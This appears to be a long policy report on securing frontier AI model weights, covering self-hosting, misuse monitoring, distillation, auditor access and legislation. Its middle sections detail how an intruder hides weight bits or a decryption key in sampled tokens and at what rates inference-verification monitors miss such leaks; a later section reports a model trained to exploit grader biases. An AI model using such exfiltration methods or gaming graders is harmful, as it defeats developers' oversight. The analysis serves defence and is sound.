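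Cohere packages its models as container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The customer downloads them with a licence number and runs them on its own machines. Mistral also lets companies that buy a licence host its commercial models themselves. Unless the supplier adds an enclave, the customer in practice has a readable copy of the weights, and only the contract forbids copying or altering them.

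These models need much less hardware than the largest ones. At their release in 2025, Cohere's Command A could run on two GPUs and Mistral Medium 3 on four, compared with 64 or more accelerators for Kimi K3. A hospital could afford a machine with two or four GPUs.

Cohere and Mistral have less to lose from a leak than OpenAI or Anthropic. Cohere has published Command A's weights under a non-commercial licence that protects its income, so a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing them from a customer such as a bank. Mistral, however, has kept Mistral Medium 3's weights private, and in 2024 an employee of an early-access customer leaked one of its models.

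This arrangement is the strongest of the four for a customer worried about continuity. If Mistral went bankrupt, a bank already running the model would not need to fetch a key or wait for an escrow agent. An American order to American developers would not directly affect a French supplier's copy in Frankfurt, although the machines would probably contain American chips. The drawbacks are that the bank gets a less capable model and must do work that AWS or Google would otherwise do, such as repairing the serving software and testing each update.

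### Misuse monitoring without the prompts

Developers look for misuse in several stages. A classifier can block a dangerous request immediately, and it works just as well on the customer's premises. A slower automated search compares many requests over days or weeks, so someone has to store them. A person may then read the suspicious requests and close the account that sent them.

The slower stages catch attacks that no single request reveals. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the campaign because it could examine activity across accounts. It would have seen none of this activity if every customer had run Claude in a separate sealed machine.

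AWS and Anthropic are trying to keep some of this monitoring without collecting customers' prompts. Under their Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a customer stores its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and an automated system reviews them there. AWS says no human review is required. If a flagged request does need a human reader, that reader should be one of the customer's own employees, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*.

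Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers can choose each part separately and that Anthropic charges nothing for it, though customers pay for storage. Anthropic planned broad availability for the autumn of 2026. In the meantime, until 31 December, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock with no retention, so Anthropic has evidently decided that some known companies can go unmonitored for a few months.

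That decision is reasonable for a bank whose users are all identifiable, supervised employees. The most likely threats are a dishonest employee and an outsider with a stolen password, and the bank wants to catch both. But an organisation's own reviewers offer no protection if the organisation itself intends the misuse. They may also lack the expertise to recognise an unusual attack, and they see only their own organisation's requests.

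The amount of work is another difficulty. Suppose a large bank sends one million requests a day and the classifier flags 0.1% of them. At two minutes each, checking the flagged requests takes

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 33 hours a day,

which is full-time work for four or five people. If only one of the million requests is really dangerous, they have to find it among about 999 false alarms. AWS can spread such work over thousands of customers and train specialists for it. A law firm with its own AI Factory would probably give the task to someone who already has another job.

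The conflict is sharpest for Fable on customers' premises. AWS promises that "no one, including AWS" can access a customer's sensitive workloads in an AI Factory. But on Bedrock, Anthropic requires human review by AWS for ordinary use of Fable, and its additional rules apply to the model everywhere. The two policies are compatible if an automated system does the review inside the building, or if the customer's employees do it under the new safeguards. AWS and Anthropic do not appear to have explained which applies. The problem is smaller for Opus customers, since AWS already lets them use models such as Opus 4.8 in the cloud without storing any prompts.

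## What can still leak from a secured model

Guards and enclaves can keep people away from a model's weights, but the model's answers still have to leave the machine. An intruder who controls the machine can hide parts of the weights in those answers. A rival can also train its own model on the answers without breaking in, so some people doubt that guarding the weights is worthwhile.

### Hidden data in ordinary answers

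Language models usually pick each token at random from several plausible ones. If "big" and "large" fit a sentence equally well, an intruder who controls the choice can use "big" for 0 and "large" for 1, which sends one bit to an accomplice who receives the answer. This is steganography, hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data. The text still makes sense, so a filter that looks for strange output may miss it.

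The developer can't close this channel without switching off the model. Its main advantage is that weights are very large compared with text. Suppose that a model with one terabyte of weights produces 10 billion tokens a day, and that each token carries 2 hidden bits. Stealing the weights then takes

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ (10,000,000,000 × 2) = 400 days.

A defence that cuts the hidden data 200-fold raises this to 80,000 days, or about 219 years. More traffic shortens the time, and so does compression:

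| Tokens a day | Size of the stolen file | Time without the defence | Time with a 200-fold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 terabyte | 400 days | 219 years |
| 100 billion | 1 terabyte | 40 days | 22 years |
| 10 billion | One sixteenth of that | 25 days | 14 years |
| 100 billion | One sixteenth | 2.5 days | 1.4 years |
| 100 billion | One hundredth | 10 hours | 80 days |

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that making weight files 16 to 100 times smaller could reduce the time for a theft from months to days. A company that serves a model needs weights it can use immediately, which limits how far it can compress them. A thief can compress them further and repair the damage later with some extra training, at far less than the cost of training a model from scratch. The full tests used small models, so the figures for a frontier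 model are uncertain.

The longer a theft takes, the more likely the developer is to notice it. If the developer has a 1% chance of noticing each day, a thief who needs 400 days has about a 2% chance (0.99⁴⁰⁰) of finishing before being noticed, while one who needs 25 days has a 78% chance.

The table also assumes that the thief's accomplices receive every answer, which is unlikely. Brown and colleagues estimate an average user's output at ten pages a day, or roughly 6,700 tokens. With 10,000 fake accounts at that rate, the theft would take about 160 years instead of 400 days. Models that also produce images, speech or video send out far more data, which leaves more room to hide stolen data.

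The draft standard for SL5 includes hardware limits on outgoing data that work on the same principle. Sending a terabyte at one megabit per second takes 93 days, but it would take about four years if the thief could use only 2 of the roughly 32 bits of text in each token.

### Recomputing the answers

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to detect hidden data. A computer's random choices normally follow from a starting number called a seed, so the same model with the same prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. An intruder who changes some of those tokens therefore leaves evidence.

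The system that passes answers to users logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server, running trusted software, takes a random sample from this log and recalculates which token the model should have picked at each position. Because the server already has the complete answer, it can check all the positions at once, which is typically several times faster than generating the answer.

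The two results do not always match, even when no one has tampered with the machine. Because computers round numbers, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost tied, that difference can change which one the model picks. In tests by Rinberg and colleagues, only about 2% of tokens could change in this way. If the verifier has to accept either of two tokens at 2% of positions, an intruder can hide at most 0.02 bits per token on average.

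They assume that the attacker controls the machine running the model and can alter every answer, while an accomplice outside chooses the prompts. But they also assume that the log and the verification server are trustworthy, that the attacker cannot predict which answers the server will check, and that nothing leaks by another route, such as a stolen drive or the timing of the answers.

The researchers tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of what the channel could otherwise carry, slowing theft more than 200-fold. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit because it counts every token the verifier would accept, so a real thief would probably extract data more slowly.

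The paper gives two different false-alarm rates, 1% in its summary and 0.01% in its list of results. If these rates are per token, even the lower one would produce a million false alarms for every 10 billion tokens checked. A security team could not investigate them one by one and would have to look for patterns among them.

The 219 years above are also too optimistic for this defence, because Rinberg and colleagues assume a thief who can use all of the outgoing traffic. In their example, the model sends out one terabyte a day, so stealing one terabyte of weights takes about a day without the check and over 200 days with it. Ten billion tokens a day are about 40 gigabytes of text, so the same theft would take 25 days without the check and about 14 years with it. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) found in August that an attacker can cut the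 slowdown from about 200-fold to about 100-fold. The theft would then take about seven years, by which time the weights would probably be worth little.

The check detects hidden data but doesn't block it. A provider could hold each answer until it passes, and generate it again if it fails, but users would have to wait longer. The check also finds bugs and unauthorised changes to the model, which gives a provider a reason to run it even if no one ever tries to steal the weights.

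### A check after every response

A patient thief can change so few tokens that no single answer looks suspicious. The verifier then has to combine evidence from many answers, but if it repeats a test often enough, it will eventually flag a machine that is leaking nothing. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 checks have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a method that avoids this problem. It works like a series of bets. The monitor starts with $1 and, after each answer, bets that the machine produces more suspicious mismatches than an honest one would. A mismatch counts for more when the two leading tokens were not close, since rounding is then a poor explanation. The monitor raises the alarm if it reaches $200, because if the machine is honest, the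 monitor cannot make money on average and has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that amount.

That gives a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. The researchers allow another 0.5% for errors in measuring how an honest machine behaves, so the total chance is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. The guarantee holds only while the model, the software and the mix of prompts stay the same as during the measurements, so a provider that updates its software has to measure again.

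They tested it on four open-weight models, with 1,000 simulated series of 250 answers for each. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught every series, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can work out where tokens are almost tied and change only those. The monitor then missed many of the slower leaks:

| Model | Slowest leak tested | Middle | Fastest |
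|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.007 bits per token, 0% caught | 0.018 bits, 46% | 0.036 bits, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.010 bits, 0% | 0.024 bits, 0% | 0.046 bits, 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 bits, 6% | 0.026 bits, 100% | 0.047 bits, 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.007 bits, 0% | 0.017 bits, 0% | 0.030 bits, 0% |

The monitor did worst on the two models that produce the most mismatches when run honestly, because leaks are easier to hide among those mismatches. A longer series might reveal some of the leaks it missed. For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues turned the 2025 method into a simple alarm that sounds at the first token it classes as dangerous. It flagged nearly every honest machine and never detected the attacker who did not know the seed. The alarm rule was their own, since the 2025 paper leaves that choice to the provider.

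Undetected leaks of weights are slow enough to be tolerable. At 0.03 bits per token and 10 billion tokens a day, stealing one terabyte takes about 72 years, or four and a half if the thief compresses the weights 16-fold.

### When the secret is a key

All these defences rely on the weights being large. If a customer already has an encrypted copy on its premises, a thief there needs only the key, which is commonly 256 bits long, and doesn't have to move a terabyte of weights. At 2 hidden bits per token, the key fits into 128 tokens, about one paragraph.

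Slowing the leak does little to protect the key. At 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key leaks in about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the October monitor raised no alarm in 250 answers leaking at that rate. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that leaks too slow to make stealing the weights practical still expose small secrets. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to hold back 256 bits would stop the model from answering.

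Someone who steals the key to a model held in the developer's own data centre still has to get the encrypted file out, so limits on how much data can leave remain useful. That obstacle disappears when a customer or an escrow agent holds an encrypted copy. Changing the key later does not help if the thief has kept a file encrypted with the old one.

Developers can also protect the key by having the program erase it before answering the first request, since an enclave needs the key only while loading the weights. An intruder who takes over the program later would find no key to send and would have to smuggle out the weights themselves. If each customer's copy has a different key, one stolen key opens only one copy. Neither measure helps against an intruder who is already inside the program when it starts, or against the physical attacks on enclaves. A developer that places encrypted weights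 on a customer's premises should therefore spend less effort on limiting the model's output and more on protecting the key during the few seconds or minutes it is in memory.

### Copying abilities through distillation

Distillation needs no hidden data, because a developer can collect a stronger model's answers and train its own model, the student, to give similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. In the full technical form, the student learns from the probability that the stronger model assigns to every possible token. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that APIs don't provide enough information for this, so outsiders have to train on the text alone.

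In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. At an assumed 2,000 tokens per exchange and $25 per million tokens, that many answers would cost about $7.5 million, far less than developing a frontier model.

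In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy and said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Lambert disagrees about how important distillation is. In *How distillation is used today*, he explains that copied answers mainly help at the start of fine-tuning, where a developer might use about a million prompts with good answers. The developer then spends a long time generating and filtering more data and training the model through reinforcement learning, by scoring its attempts at tasks. As developers do more of this, the copied answers contribute less to the final result. The strongest model is also not always the best one to copy from. Lambert thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where its own models are weak.

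*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also accepts that data from frontier models is useful but denies that it is the main cause of Chinese progress. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime. He called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime among the companies that had trained on Claude's answers.

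The dates support Lambert's view that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then not again until July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. More generally, the number of exchanges measures the companies' effort rather than what they gained. But they kept paying for new accounts as Anthropic closed the old ones, so they presumably found the answers useful.

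Experiments show that a small student model learns only part of what its teacher can do. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a model with three billion weights on answers from smaller commercial models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The student's score on school-level maths problems rose from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. On harder problems it scored only 12% to 16%, compared with 11% after training on questions and final answers alone. A company with a much larger student and millions of examples would do better.

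### Defences against distillation

Distillation is hard to prevent because developers sell the answers that imitators want. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine defences on three sets of tasks. In 26 of the 27 combinations, the student model learned almost as much as without any defence. The exception was removing the original model's written reasoning, which roughly halved what the student learned about hard maths problems. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, although some of the companies found ways to recover the original.

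*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes a newer defence that may work better. It changes the style of the answers when a request looks like part of a distillation campaign. The answers stay largely correct, but student models from several families learn less from them. The provider still has to recognise suspicious requests, and an honest customer flagged by mistake would get slightly odd answers.

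Ben Thompson, an analyst quoted by Willison (2026), considers it "nearly impossible" to stop distillation and wants US law to prevent developers from forbidding it. But safeguards can protect particular abilities. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to models it thought were less well protected.

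Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, does not carry over the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can help a student acquire dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The company has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, and outsiders would need the details of the experiments to judge how large the effect is.

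### Stealing the methods

Someone can also copy a model's abilities by learning the methods the developer used to make it. RAND calls these methods algorithmic insights, which include better model designs, ways to select training data, and ways to make a finished model run faster. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

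With help from 20 experts, they identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain insights. Most also apply to weights, but six are new, including drawing an employee into conversation, looking over someone's shoulder and hiring away staff who remember the method. Some valuable ideas can be explained in a few sentences, so their size protects them even less than a key's size protects it. The experts judged that even amateurs could exploit several routes, including exposed passwords and careless former employees.

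RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5 for weights:

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that detects intrusions on important machines |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments for different secrets, no personal devices for AI research |
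| ISL4 | Isolated networks, soundproof and shielded rooms, strict rules on foreign travel |
| ISL5 | No remote work, no one with access to two of the most secret compartments, living quarters on site |

The levels for insights build on those for weights, because anyone with access to the weights can learn some of the methods from them. A company may still choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. At the higher levels, researchers could no longer talk freely to colleagues, and Brass-Gershovich et al. expect that some measures would need government support. The experts disagreed about whether the protection would justify the loss of productivity.

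### What a thief gains over an imitator

Weights, answers and methods give their new holders different things.

| | Stolen weights | Distillation | Stolen methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the holder gets | The model itself | A different model with some of its abilities | Knowledge for building many models |
| What else is needed | Hardware to run it | A model to train, prompts and further training | Computing power, data and skilled staff |
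| Can it reach an unreleased model? | Yes | Only with access to its answers | Yes, for the methods behind it |

A thief with the weights can use the model at once, including abilities that an imitator would never think to ask about. The thief can also record the probability the model gives to every token, which makes full distillation possible. The thief can use the model to improve other models as well.

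Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which were available only to selected partners. Obtaining the weights may be the only practical way to acquire the abilities of such a model. If anyone can query a model, imitators will acquire some of its abilities anyway, and its weights will lose value as they do. Distillation is therefore a reason to relax protection sooner for widely available models, but a poor argument against guarding the newest ones.

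It also complicates the sale of sealed machines to customers. Anthropic detects distillation partly through unusual traffic, which a sealed machine would hide from it. Suppose that the machine produces 5,000 tokens a second. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, roughly the number of examples that Lambert describes for the start of fine-tuning, would take

1,000,000 × 2,000 ÷ 5,000 = 400,000 seconds,

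or less than five days. The enclave could work perfectly throughout, and the customer would still have enough material to start training a rival model. The developer would have to rely on the contract, and on any classifier inside the enclave, to prevent this.

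## Access to weights for auditors, courts and governments

Auditors, courts and governments rarely need to keep a copy of a model, but they may need more access to it than customers get. How much depends on what they want to find out.

### Four degrees of inspection

| Degree of access | What the auditor can do | A question that requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Send prompts and read the answers | Does the model refuse these 500 dangerous requests? |
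| Probabilities and internal activity | Also see the probability of each possible token and the numbers that pass between layers | How likely is a dangerous answer that the model almost never gives? |
| Fine-tuning | Also train the model further | Would a dangerous ability appear if someone trained the refusals away? |
| Full reading of weights | Also read and compare every weight | Which weights differ between the version tested in March and today's? |

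Access to token probabilities helps auditors measure rare failures. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in a million attempts. An auditor who sees only outputs needs about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With token probabilities, the auditor can calculate how likely the answer is in a single pass, by running the model on the answer's text and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This requires knowing which answer to look for.

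Fine-tuning a model shows whether it lacks dangerous knowledge or just refuses to share it. Reading the weights adds less than one might expect, because a fingerprint already shows whether a file has changed. Finding where it changed requires both versions.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls access to a model's outputs "black-box" and unrestricted access "white-box". It places "de facto white-box" access between the two: an auditor can run any process on the model through the developer's systems but cannot copy the weights. The paper also recommends access to documents, training data and the developer's own test results, because these can explain how a fault arose and the weights alone may not.

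### Whether outputs are enough

At the start of 2024, outside audits of closed models relied mainly on outputs. Casper and colleagues argue that outputs alone are not enough for a serious audit. A model accepts far more prompts than anyone can try, so auditors find mostly the failures they thought to look for. They cannot test the model separately from its filters, so they cannot tell which one stopped a dangerous answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

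An auditor with internal access can search for failures more systematically. The auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the prompt would affect the answer, and a program can use them to search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards. An auditor who sees only the model's outputs has to rely more on trial and error.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends tests of outputs because they work on any kind of model and show how the system behaves in practice. It also warns that overly broad access could weaken a company's competitive advantage or help criminals find weaknesses. But it presents access to outputs as the minimum for an audit. Outputs may well be enough to check whether a bank's model treats men and women differently, but they are much weaker evidence that a model has no hidden ability to design a weapon.

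Neither argument requires the developer to hand over a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues list ten ways of testing a model, from simple question sets to fine-tuning and the study of its internal workings. De facto white-box access allows all ten and rules out only copying the weights. However, the auditor must either trust the developer to connect the right model and run the tests faithfully, or find a way to check.

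### What internal numbers give away

An auditor who sees enough of a model's internal activity can work out its weights. Take a unit with two unknown weights, a and b. If inputs of 3 and 5 produce −1.4, and inputs of 1 and 1 produce −0.2, then

3a + 5b = −1.4
a + b = −0.2

The only solution is a = 0.2 and b = −0.4. If each unit in a layer has 4,096 inputs, an auditor who sees the exact numbers going into and coming out of the layer could work out every weight from 4,096 sufficiently different examples.

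Even access to a model's output probabilities can reveal some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two small OpenAI models through the public API for under $20. The method doesn't recover the other layers, which hold most of the weights.

Developers can therefore let auditors run calculations on a model's internal numbers but limit what they take away. For a one-terabyte model, 100 megabytes of results is 0.01% of the size of the weights. Charts, test scores and selected transcripts take up far less space.

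### Rooms, remote tools and enclaves

In the simplest arrangement, auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices, on a computer with no outside connection. They leave their phones outside, and the developer checks their notes and results before they go.

Britain used a similar arrangement to inspect telephone equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. From 2010, security-cleared British staff examined Huawei's source code at a centre in Banbury that the company owned and a government-led board oversaw. In 2018 the board reported that it could give only limited assurance about the equipment, partly because the staff could not confirm that the code they had read matched the software running in British networks. AI auditors face the same difficulty, and should compare the fingerprint of the model they examined with that of the model serving customers.

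With remote tools, an auditor can study a model without travelling to the developer's site. The auditor writes a program and sends it to the developer's system, which runs it on the model and returns only permitted results. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University in the United States, offers this kind of access to open-weight models, so researchers can read and alter the internal activity of models too large for their own machines. A closed developer could use the same design with stricter limits on what is returned, but would have to guard against programs that hide weights in the results.

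The developer can usually see the tests an auditor runs in a room or through a remote tool. That is a problem for a government whose questions about biological weapons are secret, and for any auditor who wants to reuse its questions. An enclave can keep both sides' secrets because it protects the auditor's questions the same way it protects a customer's prompts, and it releases only the scores. The two sides would still have to guard the machine together against physical attacks.

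### What trials have found

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a 2025 trial at Anthropic that gave auditors different degrees of access to a model. The researchers trained the model to get high scores from the automated grader used in its training, including by exploiting the grader's supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then gave four teams, who did not know this, three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

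Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it. The result supports the case for deeper access, but the evidence is weak because only one team lacked that access. The result also doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the training data, which some of the successful teams searched for clues.

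Government testers have found serious faults without receiving weights. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that it had given the American and British AI institutes access to versions of its models with different safeguards and to the scores its classifiers assigned to each request. Testers can use these scores, which ordinary users do not see, to judge how close each attempted attack came to success. They found a "universal jailbreak", a method that worked on many kinds of dangerous request, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards in response.

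OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute to test joint evaluation in an enclave. They used GPT-2, an old open-weight model, and public biology questions in place of a secret model and secret questions. The evaluation ran on an NVIDIA H100 without either side having to show the other its material. The procedure worked on this small model, but they did not test whether the enclave would withstand an attacker, or how easily the method would extend to a model that needs 64 accelerators.

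### The European Commission's powers

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, through its AI Office, evaluate general-purpose models. The office may do so to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

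For such an evaluation, the Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The request must give its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026.

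The Act does not require weights to leave the developer. Article 92 does not mention weights. Its wording easily covers access through a remote tool or a visit to the developer's offices, and does not clearly exclude a request for a copy. But Article 78 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to protect trade secrets, so a developer that offered full supervised access would have a good argument for refusing to hand over a copy.

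The explicit mention of source code was a defeat for some developers. Casper and colleagues note that when Google lobbied on the draft Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code.

### The American review before release

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, ten days before the suspension of Fable 5. It orders a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

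Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. The order requires safeguards for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, as well as protection against dishonest insiders. It expressly does not require anyone to obtain a licence.

The order doesn't mention weights, so it does not require developers to hand them over. It also doesn't define "access", which could mean anything from an API to a copy on a government machine. The detailed framework should have answered this, but the government had not published it by mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could receive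 a request from the European Commission that the US government bars it from fulfilling.

Critics doubt that the review is voluntary. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the government now had to approve the lists of partners with early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the system "de facto licensing" and argues that the June order against Anthropic changed the system's nature. A developer that has seen a competitor's product shut down overnight would be taking a risk by refusing a voluntary review.

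The independence of the testers is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the White House had asked officials at the Commerce Department's supposedly independent AI testing centre to report to it informally. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that the centre isn't independent of industry either, noting that METR, a non-profit that tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, receives computing credits from the laboratories it works with. More access to the model would not solve this, since an auditor under pressure can misreport what it finds in the weights as easily as it can misreport the model's answers.

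### The SAFE AI Act and its rivals

Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives want to make testing compulsory through their SAFE AI Act, which is not yet law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the act in November, and Targeted News Service recorded that a discussion draft followed on 2 December.

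*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Most of this would take effect after 18 months.

Evaluators who work inside the company don't need the weights to leave it, and neither the sponsors' announcement nor Hashim and colleagues mention a transfer. The evaluators would still be a security risk. Under RAND's scale, they would count among people with approved access, and a developer aiming for SL5 would have to escort them or vet them as thoroughly as its own staff.

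Other American proposals treat weights in different ways:

- **The FRONTIER Act** would have licensed private organisations check developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) shows that the July version counted any unauthorised access to weights as a critical safety incident, a broader definition than California's.
- **The MONITOR Act** would also use private verifiers and would require government approval before an advanced model's release.
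- **An "AI kill switch" bill** would make companies preserve weights and other records after certain incidents, so that investigators can find out what happened, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. The company could presumably keep the preserved copy itself.
- **The AI Risk Evaluation Act**, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, goes furthest. Developers would have to disclose weights, data and architecture to a programme in the Department of Energy before deployment, as MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* explains.

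If "disclose" means delivering the files, the Hawley-Blumenthal programme would hold the weights of every covered model in one place. The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, may protect secrets better than most AI companies, but the programme would still be the kind of single, valuable target that critics of key escrow warned about.

### Source code and models in court

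Courts have dealt with secret software for decades, mostly by letting the other side's experts inspect it under supervision. The federal court for Northern California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for patent and trade-secret cases. Under that order, the owner puts its source code on a computer without internet access in a secured room, often at its lawyers' office. Experts may search the code but not copy it to any device. They can ask for paper copies of limited portions they reasonably need for the case. The owner may watch them work, but not so closely that it learns the other side's legal strategy.

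Criminal courts have sometimes gone further because a defendant's liberty is at stake. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had linked a murder defendant to DNA evidence. The program's maker had argued that reading its 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. The court still considered independent examination necessary, with a protective order to safeguard the trade secrets.

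Reading is an even less practical way to examine weights, because nobody can learn much by looking through a trillion numbers. An expert has to run the model, and a laptop in a locked room is not powerful enough. Late in 2024, Ashley Belanger reported in Ars Technica that the *New York Times* and OpenAI were arguing about the cost of querying OpenAI's models in the newspaper's copyright lawsuit against the company. The newspaper expected to need about $800,000 worth of queries at retail prices, while OpenAI wanted to provide $15,000 worth for free.

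OpenAI also let the newspaper's experts search its training data on machines that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers accidentally erased some of the experts' work. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think this was intentional, but supervised access carries this risk when the company under inspection controls the machines. An independent host, or a log that neither side can alter, would reduce the risk.

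Courts can order sensitive material to leave a company. In the same litigation, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. In public cases, no court appears to have made a frontier developer deliver the weights of its main model to an opponent. A developer could argue that experts can run every relevant test on its own machines without the risk of a leak.

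### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed about what the military could do with Claude, which already ran on classified networks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop the exceptions. He threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government make companies prioritise defence orders. After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Anthropic sued in March.

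Nothing in the public record shows that the department demanded the weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that the department had demanded the removal of the two safeguards. An order under the 1950 law might have raised the question of handing over the weights, but Hegseth chose the designation instead. Lawyers disagreed about whether that law could force a company to supply a product it doesn't sell, such as Claude without restrictions.

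Control over the running model did become an issue in court. The government argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public-sector business, replied that the company had no remote off switch and could not install an update without approval from the government and its cloud provider, as Wired reported in March. If so, the military was already protected against a sudden shutdown by the developer, even though, as far as is publicly known, it did not hold a readable copy of the weights.

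### Verification between states

If governments agreed to limit the development or use of the most capable models, each would want evidence that the others were complying. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how countries such as the United States and China could check on each other.

Keeping weights at a few sites would make it easier to monitor every running copy of a model, which is one of the hardest tasks. If the weights cannot leave a data centre, inspectors need to watch only that data centre. After a single leak, someone could run the model on chips the inspectors don't know about. The agreement would therefore include protection against theft, and a country with weak security could break it without meaning to.

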